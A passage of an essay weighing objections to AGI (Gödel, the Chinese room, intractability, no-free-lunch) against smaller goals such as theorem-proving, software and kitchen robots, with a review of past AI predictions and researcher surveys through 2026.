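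Their slogan is that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. They expect a system that does both to perform worse than a specialist unless it develops separate specialised parts, as some language models do by sending different inputs to different parts of the network. They may be right, but this isn't an objection to AGI, because a single system with many specialised parts could have the breadth of a human being, whose brain has specialised parts too.

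Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence." Universal intelligence means acting intelligently in every computable environment. Hassabis used "general intelligence" to mean an architecture that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said that human brains and today's large AI models both come close to this, because they are approximate Turing machines. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns. On chess, he found it more remarkable that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented the game at all.

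Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that the brain is approximately a Turing machine. They add that even if it were, people would have too little time, memory and attention to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right that the fraction is tiny, but nearly all the other problems may be as useless as the patternless picture rules.

Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines isn't much help either. An ordinary laptop is an approximate Turing machine too, but running a program is different from learning which program a new task requires. A learner could try every program in turn, but this would take far too long except on the simplest tasks. His observation about chess is better evidence of human breadth, because it concerns what people have done with limited time and memory.

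The disagreement about whether AGI is possible is small. Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence," which could learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and learn useful tasks they can't. Most definitions of AGI require less than that. The main measure of progress would be how quickly a system learns new tasks, which is close to ARC Prize's approach. They anticipate the complaint that they are arguing about a word, and reply that the name of a field's main goal affects what researchers try to build. If researchers believe that people are the model of generality, they may settle for imitating them. That is a sensible worry about research priorities, but not a reason to think a machine with human breadth is impossible.

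LeCun has a separate objection to current methods. He thinks language models won't lead to human-level AI because the physical world is too complicated to capture by predicting text, and he points out that robots still can't do what a cat can. This objection could be correct even if human intelligence is general in every sense that matters.

### General at which tasks?

Majumdar draws a different lesson from no-free-lunch results. In his notation, a claim about AGI has to take the form

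AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B),

where A is the system, T is a family of tasks, μ is the distribution that determines how often each task comes up, Π measures performance, and B is a budget of time, memory and other resources. If a claim leaves these out, he considers it "not false but undefined." He therefore regards forecasts of when AGI will arrive as meaningless unless they specify the tasks.

His proof that generality depends on the distribution is simple. Unless a system does equally well at every task, whether it passes can depend on which tasks come up. A guarantee that holds for every distribution can therefore be no higher than the system's worst score. If a system scores 95 percent on ninety-nine tasks and 10 percent on the hundredth, its guaranteed score is only 10 percent, because the hundredth task might come up every time.

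Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make a system stop being an AGI. His theorem doesn't show this, because its proof requires a change larger than the permitted failure rate. A tiny change is enough only for a system that is already at that limit. Suppose the definition allows failure on 5 percent of tasks, and a system fails on 1 percent. If tasks that it always fails replace 1 percent of the mix, its failure rate rises to about 2 percent, and it still qualifies. Those tasks would have to replace just over 4 percent of the mix to disqualify it.

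Another of his results uses Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result about predicting whether programs stop. He argues that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI, so a system can't rely on such an algorithm to certify itself or an improved successor. This limit on certifying AGI doesn't prevent anyone from building it. People can still test a particular system on a sample of tasks and estimate how often it fails, just as they test new drugs without a procedure that can correctly judge every possible chemical.

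Majumdar says his framework is not an argument against progress in AI. His demand for a stated set of tasks is reasonable. He objects to "human-level" as a standard because people differ and nobody has agreed on a list of human tasks or how much each should count. The choice of list could decide whether a system that writes good software but can't run a kitchen counts as an AGI, though a machine that matched skilled people at everything would pass on any list of human tasks.

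## Which objections would also rule out smaller goals?

Someone can think AGI is impossible and still expect a great deal from AI. Landgrebe and Smith call AGI mathematically impossible, but the final chapter of their book describes much that AI can still achieve, according to the summary in Mind Matters' *New Routledge Book on AI* (2023). Whether another objection leaves as much room depends on its scope, meaning the set of machine abilities it would rule out if it were correct. Scope is easiest to judge against definite targets, such as these:

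- A machine proves a theorem that nobody has proved before.
- A machine finishes, without help, a software job that would take a skilled programmer a week.
- A robot tidies a kitchen it has never been in, to the owner's satisfaction.

AI systems have already proved new theorems, so any objection that rules this out must be wrong somewhere. The table shows what each objection, if correct, would imply for the three targets.

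| Objection | What it denies | Scope | New theorem | Week-long software task | Unfamiliar kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel's theorem | One machine can match everything a mathematician can prove | One specially built sentence for each machine | No obstacle, unless the theorem is the machine's own Gödel sentence | No obstacle | No obstacle |
| Chinese room | Running a program is enough for understanding | Understanding, not performance | No obstacle | No obstacle | No obstacle |
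| Know-how | Rules and lists can capture everyday skill | Hand-written programs and, less clearly, machines that learn | Small obstacle, because finding a proof may take judgement | Some obstacle, where the job depends on unstated wishes | Large obstacle |
| Complex systems | Anyone can obtain adequate models of people and their surroundings | Open-ended situations | Small obstacle | Some obstacle, but less if people review the work | Large obstacle |
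| Intractable learning | Any practical method can learn human-like behaviour from examples | All of human behaviour, and perhaps language or reasoning alone | Large obstacle if proofs need human-like reasoning | Large obstacle on the same condition | Large obstacle if tidying needs human-like perception |
| No general intelligence | Any system, including a person, is fully general | Claims of unlimited breadth | No obstacle to a specialist | No obstacle to a specialist | No obstacle to a specialist |
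| "Present methods will not scale" | Larger versions of today's systems will become AGI | Today's methods, until somebody finds better ones | No obstacle to theorems like those already proved | Depends on why scaling fails | Depends on why scaling fails |

### Objections that leave the targets alone

Lucas's argument has the narrowest scope. He wrote that machines can already "in many respects produce truths of arithmetic far better than human beings can," and he called the question a machine can't answer "rather niggling, even trivial." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his target as a machine with "the same cognitive abilities as humans." A machine that lacked only the ability to prove its own Gödel sentence would not be the same as a mind, but it could still do any job that didn't need that ability, such as writing software or tidying kitchens.

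The Chinese room argument has no bearing on performance. Searle says a programmed computer understands as much as an adding machine does, "namely, exactly nothing," but an adding machine still adds correctly. The claim that no intelligence is general doesn't rule out the targets either. LeCun and his colleagues make it to recommend specialised systems, and a specialised system could reach any one of the three.

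### Objections about context

The arguments from know-how and complex systems affect smaller goals because both start from particular things that people do well. In 1965 Dreyfus thought that machines were suited to well-defined problems but not to everyday activities. He put chess and the harder kinds of theorem in between. Chess, for example, has exact rules but too many possibilities to check. By this standard, kitchen work is the least likely target because it is an everyday activity.

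It is harder to tell how much the argument from complex systems rules out. The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), which announced Landgrebe and Smith's book, credits AI with successes in translating text and recognising images. Sentences and photographs come from the same complex world as everything else people do, so that world's complexity alone can't rule out a useful machine. In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith say that mathematics can model complex systems "only partially, approximately, and for limited purposes," and each of the three targets is a limited purpose.

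They are particularly critical of AI-written software, which they say contains too many errors and is written without regard for the design of the larger system, raising maintenance costs and causing outages. But in a footnote they call language models "very effective and efficient" in software engineering if people review the output carefully. So their objection applies to a goal that requires the machine to work for a week without review, but hardly to one that allows review.

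They also predict that machines won't cope with text sequences absent from their training material. Taken literally, this would rule out proving a new theorem, because a new proof is such a sequence. Some of their own evidence also counts against the prediction. SWE-bench Pro, a 2025 test of programming ability, used code that was not publicly available, to make it less likely that models had trained on the answers. Leading models scored about 23 percent when it was released, compared with more than 70 percent on an older test whose solutions had partly leaked into training data. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new test was also harder. The score is poor, but machines that couldn't cope with unfamiliar code at all would have scored close to zero.

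The prediction may still hold for some kinds of novelty. An unfamiliar kitchen differs from familiar ones in its layout, objects and owner's habits, and a mistake there can break a glass. Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody could ever collect suitable data on practical skill. If that were true, it would apply directly to this target.

### The objection to present methods

Van Rooij and colleagues quote the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who compared progress in their field to rapid hill-climbing and asked whether it was "the right hill." Even if the field's current approach doesn't lead to AGI, it may still work for writing software.

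This objection is much narrower than Lucas's, because it leaves open whether some other method could produce AGI. But it can be a stronger reason to doubt a target with a near deadline. Anyone who hopes to reach a target within two years will probably have to use something close to present methods. Lucas's argument would not count against that target even if it were sound.

How many smaller goals the scaling objection threatens depends on why scaling fails. If models need too many examples to learn something new, the objection doesn't threaten tasks with plenty of examples. If models become unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, it threatens the kitchen task and any software job with unusual requirements.

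### Putting numbers on it

Let A mean that somebody builds AGI by a certain date, and T that a machine reaches a given target by the same date. Then

P(T) = P(A) × P(T | A) + P(not A) × P(T | not A).

Here P(T | A) is the probability of the target if AGI arrives, and P(T | not A) is its probability if AGI does not. If AGI requires the ability that the target tests, P(T | A) is 1. The target is then at least as probable as AGI, because a machine can reach it in every future with AGI and perhaps in some others.

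Whether AGI requires achieving a particular smaller goal depends on how AGI is defined. A definition based on the mental abilities of a well-educated adult doesn't require a robot that can tidy a kitchen. It may not require proving a new theorem either, since most well-educated adults have never done so. If AGI doesn't require a goal, that goal could turn out to be less likely than AGI.

To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose that AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving by the date. The target is certain if AGI arrives and has a 60 percent chance if it doesn't. Then

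P(T) = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.62.

If a philosopher proved that AGI is impossible, by an argument that has no bearing on the target, the chance of the target would fall from 62 percent to 60 percent. The fall is P(A) × (1 − P(T | not A)), so it cannot exceed the original probability of AGI. For someone who had given AGI a 50 percent chance, the same proof would lower the chance of the target from 80 percent to 60 percent, because more of that person's confidence in the target depended on AGI.

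An objection whose premises also apply to the target has a much larger effect. Suppose it rules out AGI and also lowers the target's chance without AGI from 60 percent to 20 percent. The target's overall chance is then 20 percent. Nearly all of that fall comes from the second change, which would reduce the overall chance to 24 percent even if AGI's chance stayed at 5 percent.

Anyone who sets the probability of AGI to zero should check whether the reason also changes the probability of the smaller target. Suppose the target's 60 percent is an average over two equally likely cases. If present methods stall, the target has a 40 percent chance, and if they don't, it has an 80 percent chance. Someone who becomes convinced that present methods will stall, and that AGI is therefore out of reach, should lower the target's probability to 40 percent.

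Some objections to AGI start from the claim that a smaller goal is impossible, so they rule out both. For example, if no machine could learn to handle the things in an unfamiliar kitchen, then no machine could do everything people do, and AGI in that sense would be impossible too.

### Are language and reasoning too open-ended?

Van Rooij and colleagues make the most ambitious attempt to extend an objection to smaller goals. They accept that a program can play chess, which has a fixed board and a few exact rules, without being able to wash dishes or diagnose an illness. But they argue that their result about human behaviour as a whole also covers "substantive" abilities such as language, reasoning, problem-solving and perception. A person can play chess, wonder why the opponent has angrily left the room, and later use the scene in a novel, so human reasoning has to deal with almost anything.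 Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Language, reasoning and similar abilities apply to an unlimited range of situations.
2. Each of them is therefore already general in the way that human thought is, so learning any one of them from examples is intractable.
3. Building a mind piece by piece would not help. Even if engineers could model the pieces, no tractable method could put them together, because it would then be a tractable way to model all of human thought.

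If step 2 were correct, it would threaten both the theorem and the software task, since both involve reasoning. But step 2 doesn't follow from step 1. Addition also applies to an unlimited range of cases, yet children learn a short method that works for all of them. The original proof used no facts about people, and replacing "human behaviour" with "language" adds no facts about language.

Guerzhoy notes that some image-recognition problems are solved, although image recognition in general is not. He concludes that any claim that a particular problem is intractable "must refer to the specific structure of the problem." To rule out the software target on these grounds, someone would have to identify a feature of week-long programming jobs that makes them intractable to learn.

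Van Rooij and colleagues also say that AI systems will remain "wrong in exponentially many situations." This could be true even of an extremely reliable system. If 100 binary digits describe a situation, there are about 10³⁰ possible situations. A system that failed in only one in a billion of them would still be wrong in more than 10²¹. How reliable it is in practice depends on how often users meet those situations.

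Step 3 is valid if learning human thought as a whole is intractable. Small problems that are easy to solve separately can be hard to solve together. For example, a party host can easily satisfy a single condition such as "Ann comes, Bob comes or Carl stays away." But with many such conditions, no known method can always quickly tell whether any guest list satisfies them all.

But even then, step 3 would be an argument against assembling a complete mind, not against building the pieces. Someone who wants a machine to prove theorems doesn't need to combine it with one that washes dishes. If only the full assembly is intractable, many smaller goals are achievable.

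Most useful targets do require combining some abilities. A kitchen robot has to combine vision, grip and planning, and a programmer has to understand a request, design a solution and find errors. Combining these abilities may be very difficult, but the argument doesn't establish when it becomes intractable. And if the theorem doesn't apply to human behaviour, as Guerzhoy argues, combining them leads to no contradiction.

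### Does a useful machine have to behave like a person?

Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is about imitating people. A program succeeds in a situation s if its response belongs to B_s, the set of things that people might do there. A target has a different test, which could be written as

Pr[A(s) ∈ U_s] ≥ θ,

where U_s is the set of results that the judge would accept and θ is the required success rate. B_s and U_s can be very different. When mathematicians try to prove a famous open conjecture, nearly all of them fail, so B_s consists almost entirely of failed attempts, whereas U_s contains only valid proofs. A machine that proves the conjecture passes the useful test by doing something that people hardly ever do.

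A machine with a smaller goal may also have more to learn from. In van Rooij and colleagues' set-up, the engineer's only information about the task comes from examples of human behaviour. A machine that proves theorems can also try many proofs and use a proof-checking program to find out which are valid. Some theorems will still be hard to prove, because a proof can be simple to check but very hard to find. That difficulty comes from the mathematics, not from having to act like a person.

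Software is partly like this. Automatic tests can check whether a program runs and gives the right output, but not whether it is what the client had in mind. Tidying a kitchen depends even more on human judgement. A robot has to predict whether the owner would consider the drawing on the table rubbish, and no checking program can settle that. But the robot doesn't have to tidy as a person would. It could work all night with three arms and ask about anything doubtful, if the rules allowed questions. It needs to know what people want in a kitchen, which is only a small part of human behaviour.

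Van Rooij and colleagues have a good reason to care whether AI systems resemble the human mind. Their paper is about how AI can help cognitive science, and they worry that researchers in that field will mistake AI systems for models of the mind. A machine that wrote excellent software in an entirely unhuman way could badly mislead a psychologist, but it would still be useful to its customers.

### Why a plausible target doesn't make AGI plausible

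People can also make the opposite mistake of inferring that AGI is plausible because a target is plausible. If AGI requires the target, AGI can't be more probable than the target, but its probability can be anything from that value down to zero. In the illustration, the probability of AGI was 5 percent when the target's was 62 percent, and zero when the target's was 60 percent. If the target is certain to be reached, AGI could have any probability.

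A longer list of plausible targets doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that AGI required just twenty abilities, and that machines had a 90 percent chance of acquiring each one by a certain date. If the chances were independent, the probability of acquiring all twenty would be

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12,

or about 12 percent. If all twenty depended on the same breakthrough, it would be 90 percent. It could even be zero, if every possible future lacked at least one of them. Someone who finds each ability plausible therefore still needs a reason to expect them all together. Even then, twenty separate machines with one ability each would not be an AGI, and the list might leave out something that AGI needs.

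Van Rooij and colleagues make a related point about claims that AGI is inevitable. They compare building AGI to searching for an object among a vast number of possibilities. Anyone who says the search is bound to succeed must have a method and be able to show that it would find the object in a realistic time. This demand is fair, and nobody has met it. It would be too strict for someone who says only that AGI is likely, or who predicts that a robot will tidy an unfamiliar kitchen by 2030. But a person who thinks AGI is likely still needs evidence about how abilities combine, such as a single system that learns many unrelated tasks without getting worse at the ones it already knew.

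## How have predictions about particular tasks turned out?

Since the 1950s, people have been predicting what computers will and won't do. Many of these predictions were about a specific task, so anyone can check the result. Optimists and skeptics have both made bad mistakes. Some well-known predictions have also changed as people repeated them, so the original wording matters.

### Chess within ten years

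In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made four predictions about the next ten years in a speech that he published with his colleague Allen Newell. Dean and Naibo (2024) quote two of them in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, that "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" and that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem."

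The chess prediction came true about thirty years late, in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. When the theorem prediction came true depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program by William McCune settled the Robbins problem, a question about the axioms of Boolean algebra that had been open since the 1930s. If that result is too minor to count, the prediction may not have come true until 2026. Simon was right about what computers would eventually do, but they took roughly four times as long as he expected, or longer.

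People often shorten a third prediction to say that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Simon's full sentence continued with "or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs," which makes the prediction much easier to satisfy.

Marvin Minsky made a vaguer and bolder prediction in 1967, writing that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm." He gave no test, but the prediction was wrong on any reasonable reading. A generation later, in the mid-1990s, computers still couldn't hold a conversation or reliably recognise a cat in a photograph. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he said the magazine had misquoted him.

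Hubert Dreyfus denied in print that he had made the doubters' best-known chess prediction, that computers would be unable to play the game. In 1965 he wrote that no program could play "even amateur chess," but he was describing the programs of the day. His denial came after he lost in 1967 to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, which delighted his opponents. He had said that Simon's predictions would fail, and they did. But he had also stressed that programs lacked a human player's sense of where to look, and Deep Blue managed without one by examining about 200 million positions a second.

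Others predicted what would follow from success at chess. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength "would bring us within an ace of" ultra-intelligent machines, according to *What is AGI?*, an article from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Programs reached that strength around 1990, but ultra-intelligence did not follow. Newell and his co-authors had been more careful in 1958. They thought a good chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, but added that there might be a trick to chess, as different from human thought as a wheel is from a leg.

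### A cup of coffee

In July 2007 Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak told an interviewer that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee, never." *An Unachievable Goal?* (Charcoal Design, 2007), a blog post, quoted the prediction and disputed it. Taken literally, the prediction failed within about ten years, because a San Francisco café had a robot arm serving coffee by 2017.

People usually repeat a version that is harder to refute, in which nobody will ever build a robot that can "walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee." MIRI traces this wording to a 2011 paper. The paraphrase is fair, because Wozniak went on to describe the robot opening the door, taking a wrong turn, finding the kitchen and working out which object might be the coffee machine. The coffee test for AGI came from this prediction.

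Robots have since done several parts of the job. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data, although it sometimes failed. That November the company reported that a robot had made espresso drinks for 13 hours on a professional machine, but that robot had practised with the machine. Neither demonstration met Wozniak's challenge, which requires a robot to carry out the many steps of making coffee in an unfamiliar house.

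Household robots were less independent. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot priced at $20,000. If NEO couldn't do a chore, an employee could operate it remotely with the owner's permission. Chores done this way don't show what the robot can do on its own, though the service may still be useful.

Wozniak seems to have moved away from "never." He later told the manufacturing magazine Assembly that he expected humanoid robots to become common in homes and factories in the near future. He also challenged entrepreneurs to build one that could walk into his house and brew a perfect cup of coffee.

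Wozniak was more perceptive about how such a robot would have to be made. In 2007 he said that nobody could program the skill and that a robot would have to learn it, partly by watching people. The blog Charcoal Design called this a huge logical leap, pointing out that Deep Blue's programmers had programmed its chess skill themselves. The blog said engineers would program walking quite easily once they understood it. Physical Intelligence's robots learned largely from recordings of people guiding robots through the chores, which fits Wozniak's prediction better than his critic's view.

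### Left turns and cats

In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that computers would struggle to take over. They argued that a driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to weigh so many factors that it was hard to imagine anyone finding a set of rules for it. DARPA's first desert race, held that year, seemed to support them, since the best vehicle covered about seven miles. But a car completed the 2005 race, and in 2010 Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads with occasional human help.

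Optimists have also been wrong, by predicting success too early. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have "over a million robotaxis on the road" the following year. Tesla had none in 2020, and began a small service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car to monitor it.

Waymo, Google's sister company, got further. By the spring of 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week in several American cities, and that year its cars passed 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The cars drove only in areas the company had mapped. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many of the cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars could treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but too many of them had sent confirmation requests to remote staff at once. Driverless taxi services have therefore been achieved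 within set areas, but it is much harder to build a car that can drive wherever and whenever a person can.

Yann LeCun has often contrasted these cars with teenagers, who learn to drive in about twenty hours. In July 2026 he was still using driving, household robots and cats to argue that current AI is limited. His comparison is about how much experience a learner needs, so Waymo's success doesn't refute it. But teenagers have already spent sixteen years seeing, moving and watching other people drive, so twenty hours understates the experience they need to learn.

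At least one of LeCun's predictions failed quickly. On a podcast in January 2022, he said that if you push a table, an object sitting on it moves too, that no text explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. He can reasonably reply that a correct answer in words doesn't give a robot a cat's sense of balance and friction, but that is a different claim from the one he made on the podcast.

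### Proofs that were supposed to stay hard

In the 1970s the mathematician James Lighthill and the computer scientist Michael Rabin argued that AI would run into mathematical limits, because the number of possibilities to search grows explosively. Dean and Naibo, who are philosophers, revived a version of this argument in 2024 and applied it to the discovery of proofs. Advances in computing, they wrote, "will not radically alter" the fact that settling open questions is "an inherently difficult problem." The core of their reasoning is:

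1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics.
2. The difficulty of finding them is well measured by the general problem of determining whether any given statement follows from the axioms.
3. No algorithm can solve that general problem for every statement, and complexity theory gives further reasons to think it hard.
4. Open questions will therefore remain difficult for computers, for essentially the same reason that they are difficult for people.

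Computers had already settled some open questions, including the Robbins problem. Dean and Naibo replied that these successes came from brute-force search, meaning refined ways of generating candidates and testing them. They concluded that such methods could decide only statements of low logical complexity, which have the form

∃n R(n),

or "some number n has the property R," where a computer can check R for each number. A computer that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually find such a number if there is one. Statements of the form

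∀n R(n),

or "every number has the property R," are different. Checking cases can refute such a statement but can never prove it, because there is always another number to check.

Some results from summer 2026 still fit this pattern. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reports that two people announced within a week of each other in late July that old conjectures were false, including one that had stood for 153 years. Disproving a conjecture often means finding a single counterexample, and computers are good at searching for those.

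Later results did not fit this account. In October OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer found in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that only 78 of them, or 21 percent, were counterexamples. Most of the others proved or disproved general statements. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing, too little for the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before. OpenAI had to withdraw three of the proofs and repair 14, but Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics.

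On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The hypothesis is equivalent to a claim that every natural number has a certain property, and because there are infinitely many natural numbers, checking them one by one could not have proved it.

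Alpöge wrote the proof in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They isolated the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file, confirmed with two tools that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and ran the proof through several independent checkers. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 of the proof's modules compiled without error.

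The proof has settled whether the hypothesis is true, but it lacks an explanation that people can follow, so no one yet understands why it is true. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop."

Dean and Naibo could answer that "this statement has a proof" is itself an existence claim, whatever the statement says, so a computer that finds a proof has found an object of the kind ∃n R(n) describes. But the same is true of every proof a human has found, so this answer doesn't show a limit specific to machines.

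The term "brute force" has a similar problem. An alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 symbols, and no computer could test more than a negligible share of them. A program that finds long proofs must therefore be very good at selecting which steps to try. If such a selective search still counts as brute force, much of what mathematicians do might count too.

The theorem behind step 3 is still true, and no machine will ever settle every mathematical question. OpenAI's model also failed on most of the problems it attempted, producing 372 results from about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9 percent. The weak step is step 2, because the hardest cases of the general problem turned out to be a poor guide to the problems mathematicians had chosen to work on. The hardest learning problems are similarly a poor guide to learning from people.

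In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That was more than from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Hardly anyone expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. In March, Tao had said that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. He may still be right about that, but nobody can say how much of the proof is new until people understand it.

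The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI had solved another, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, whether any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and they gave it a 10 percent chance.

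A single surprise doesn't prove that a 10 percent forecast was unreasonable, since things with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten. Forecasters can measure the damage with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened. Here it is

(0.10 − 1)² = 0.81.

A score of zero is perfect, and a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. Only an average over many forecasts shows whether a forecaster is reliable. Still, Williams reports that prediction markets had also given the Riemann hypothesis low odds, so the superforecasters weren't the only ones who were wrong.

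One optimist, Art Quaife, who worked on automated reasoning, wrote in 1992 that "the time will come" when the Riemann hypothesis and Goldbach's conjecture would be "fair game" for computers. He turned out to be right about the Riemann hypothesis 34 years later. But he gave no date, so he could hardly have been proved wrong, and the programs he had in mind used formal logic and had little in common with a language model.

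### Tests that machines have not seen

In October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith made a prediction more specific than their claim about AGI. They expect tests to expose machines if the test material stays out of the training data, is constantly renewed and can't be gamed because, they say, machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material." Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model processes.

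They have good grounds for distrusting older tests. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, the older programming test, because some of its solutions had leaked into training data. But other faults in the test lowered models' scores. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, including some tests that rejected correct solutions.

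ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions, is a better trial of the prediction, because its makers keep the games used for scoring out of public view. When it appeared in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the leading models scored under 1 percent. The scores then rose as follows:

| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | Under 1% | |
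| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The November figures come from two newsletters by Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted ARC Prize for GPT-6.2 Astra's results. The test results seemed to strongly support Landgrebe and Smith in March, but already seemed to count against them by the time they published their prediction.

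They could object that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't meet their conditions. Its games have fixed rules, the collection isn't constantly renewed, and AI companies had half a year to train on similar games. The last point has some weight because nobody outside the companies knows how much of the rise came from such practice. But practice on similar games would not have put the hidden games into the training data, so a model that wins them is coping with sequences it has never seen.

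Open mathematical problems are an even stricter test in one respect, because nobody knows the answers, so none can leak. Mathematicians also keep posing new ones. A 9 percent success rate on such problems is far too high for machines that can only repeat familiar sequences.

Landgrebe and Smith say that the failure they predict is "already obvious" from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues. The paper did find a similar failure. One model could make as many as 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, a common textbook puzzle, but went wrong within about five moves in a less familiar river-crossing puzzle. This was good evidence that the models of early 2025 relied heavily on familiarity, but it is weak evidence about the models of a year and a half later, which can win unfamiliar games.

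Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about open-ended life remains untested. Nobody has compared machines with people on a constantly changing test of, say, nursing or household work, and the prediction may be right. They also treat their larger claim, that AGI is impossible, as independent of any such result. They write that failures on benchmarks would not prove it, and that successes show only that a machine has done well on one fixed sample of tasks.

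In 2024, van Rooij and colleagues made an even longer-term prediction, that any system built "within the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent capacity of a mind. They don't say how to recognise a coherent capacity, so it may be unclear whether they were right even after those decades have passed.

### How each side went wrong

The optimists' typical mistake was to predict too early a date for a task because a first program had worked or progress had been quick, as Simon did with chess and Musk with self-driving taxis. They were often right that a machine could do the task, but they ignored how much work it would take to turn a demonstration into a dependable system.

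Doubters were often right when they said that a particular deadline would be missed or that the machines of the day lacked some ability, but often wrong when they said that machines would never do something. When they were wrong, they had usually spotted a real weakness in one method and assumed that the next method would share it. Levy and Murnane thought driving was a matter of finding rules, but engineers trained cars on examples. Dean and Naibo described AI mathematics as brute-force search just before language models became good at choosing promising steps.

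AI has also progressed faster than recent forecasts predicted in mathematics, but more slowly than optimists expected in homes and on roads. One likely reason is that a failed proof has almost no consequences and the system can try again immediately, whereas a robot that drops a glass has to wait for someone to clean up.

These predictions can't give a reliable error rate for either side. People remember the spectacular failures and forget the dull predictions that came true, so a collection of famous forecasts will make both sides look less accurate than they were.

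### What surveys of researchers add

Surveys avoid that problem by asking many people the same question. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. Their combined forecast was at least a 50 percent chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, and at least a 50 percent chance that it could fine-tune a language model without help. Well before 2028, coding agents were doing both kinds of work.

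The forecasts for human work as a whole are harder to interpret. Some researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50 percent until 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close together because occupations are made up of tasks.

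The dates also changed quickly. A year earlier, researchers answering the same questions had given 2060 for the automation of all tasks and 2164 for all occupations. Nothing that happened in AI between the two surveys could have brought the date for occupations 48 years closer but the date for tasks only 13. These researchers clearly knew a good deal about websites and language models, but their distant dates seem to reflect the wording of the question at least as much as any knowledge of the future.

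In a survey for its 2025 panel on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Of the 475 people who answered, most of them academics, 76 percent thought this "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The result is good evidence that confidence in scaling was a minority view among researchers in early 2025, but it is nearly impossible to score as a forecast. The question had no deadline, the respondents had no agreed test for AGI, and "current approaches" meant something different by the end of 2026, when trial and error made up far more of models' training and models worked in teams of agents.

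## How do researchers justify smaller goals without promising AGI?

Most of the people who answered the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's survey doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, but AI was still their field. Researchers in that position have given five main reasons for working on a smaller goal:

1. The result is useful in itself.
2. Any route to AGI would need it.
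3. Other people can check whether somebody has reached it.
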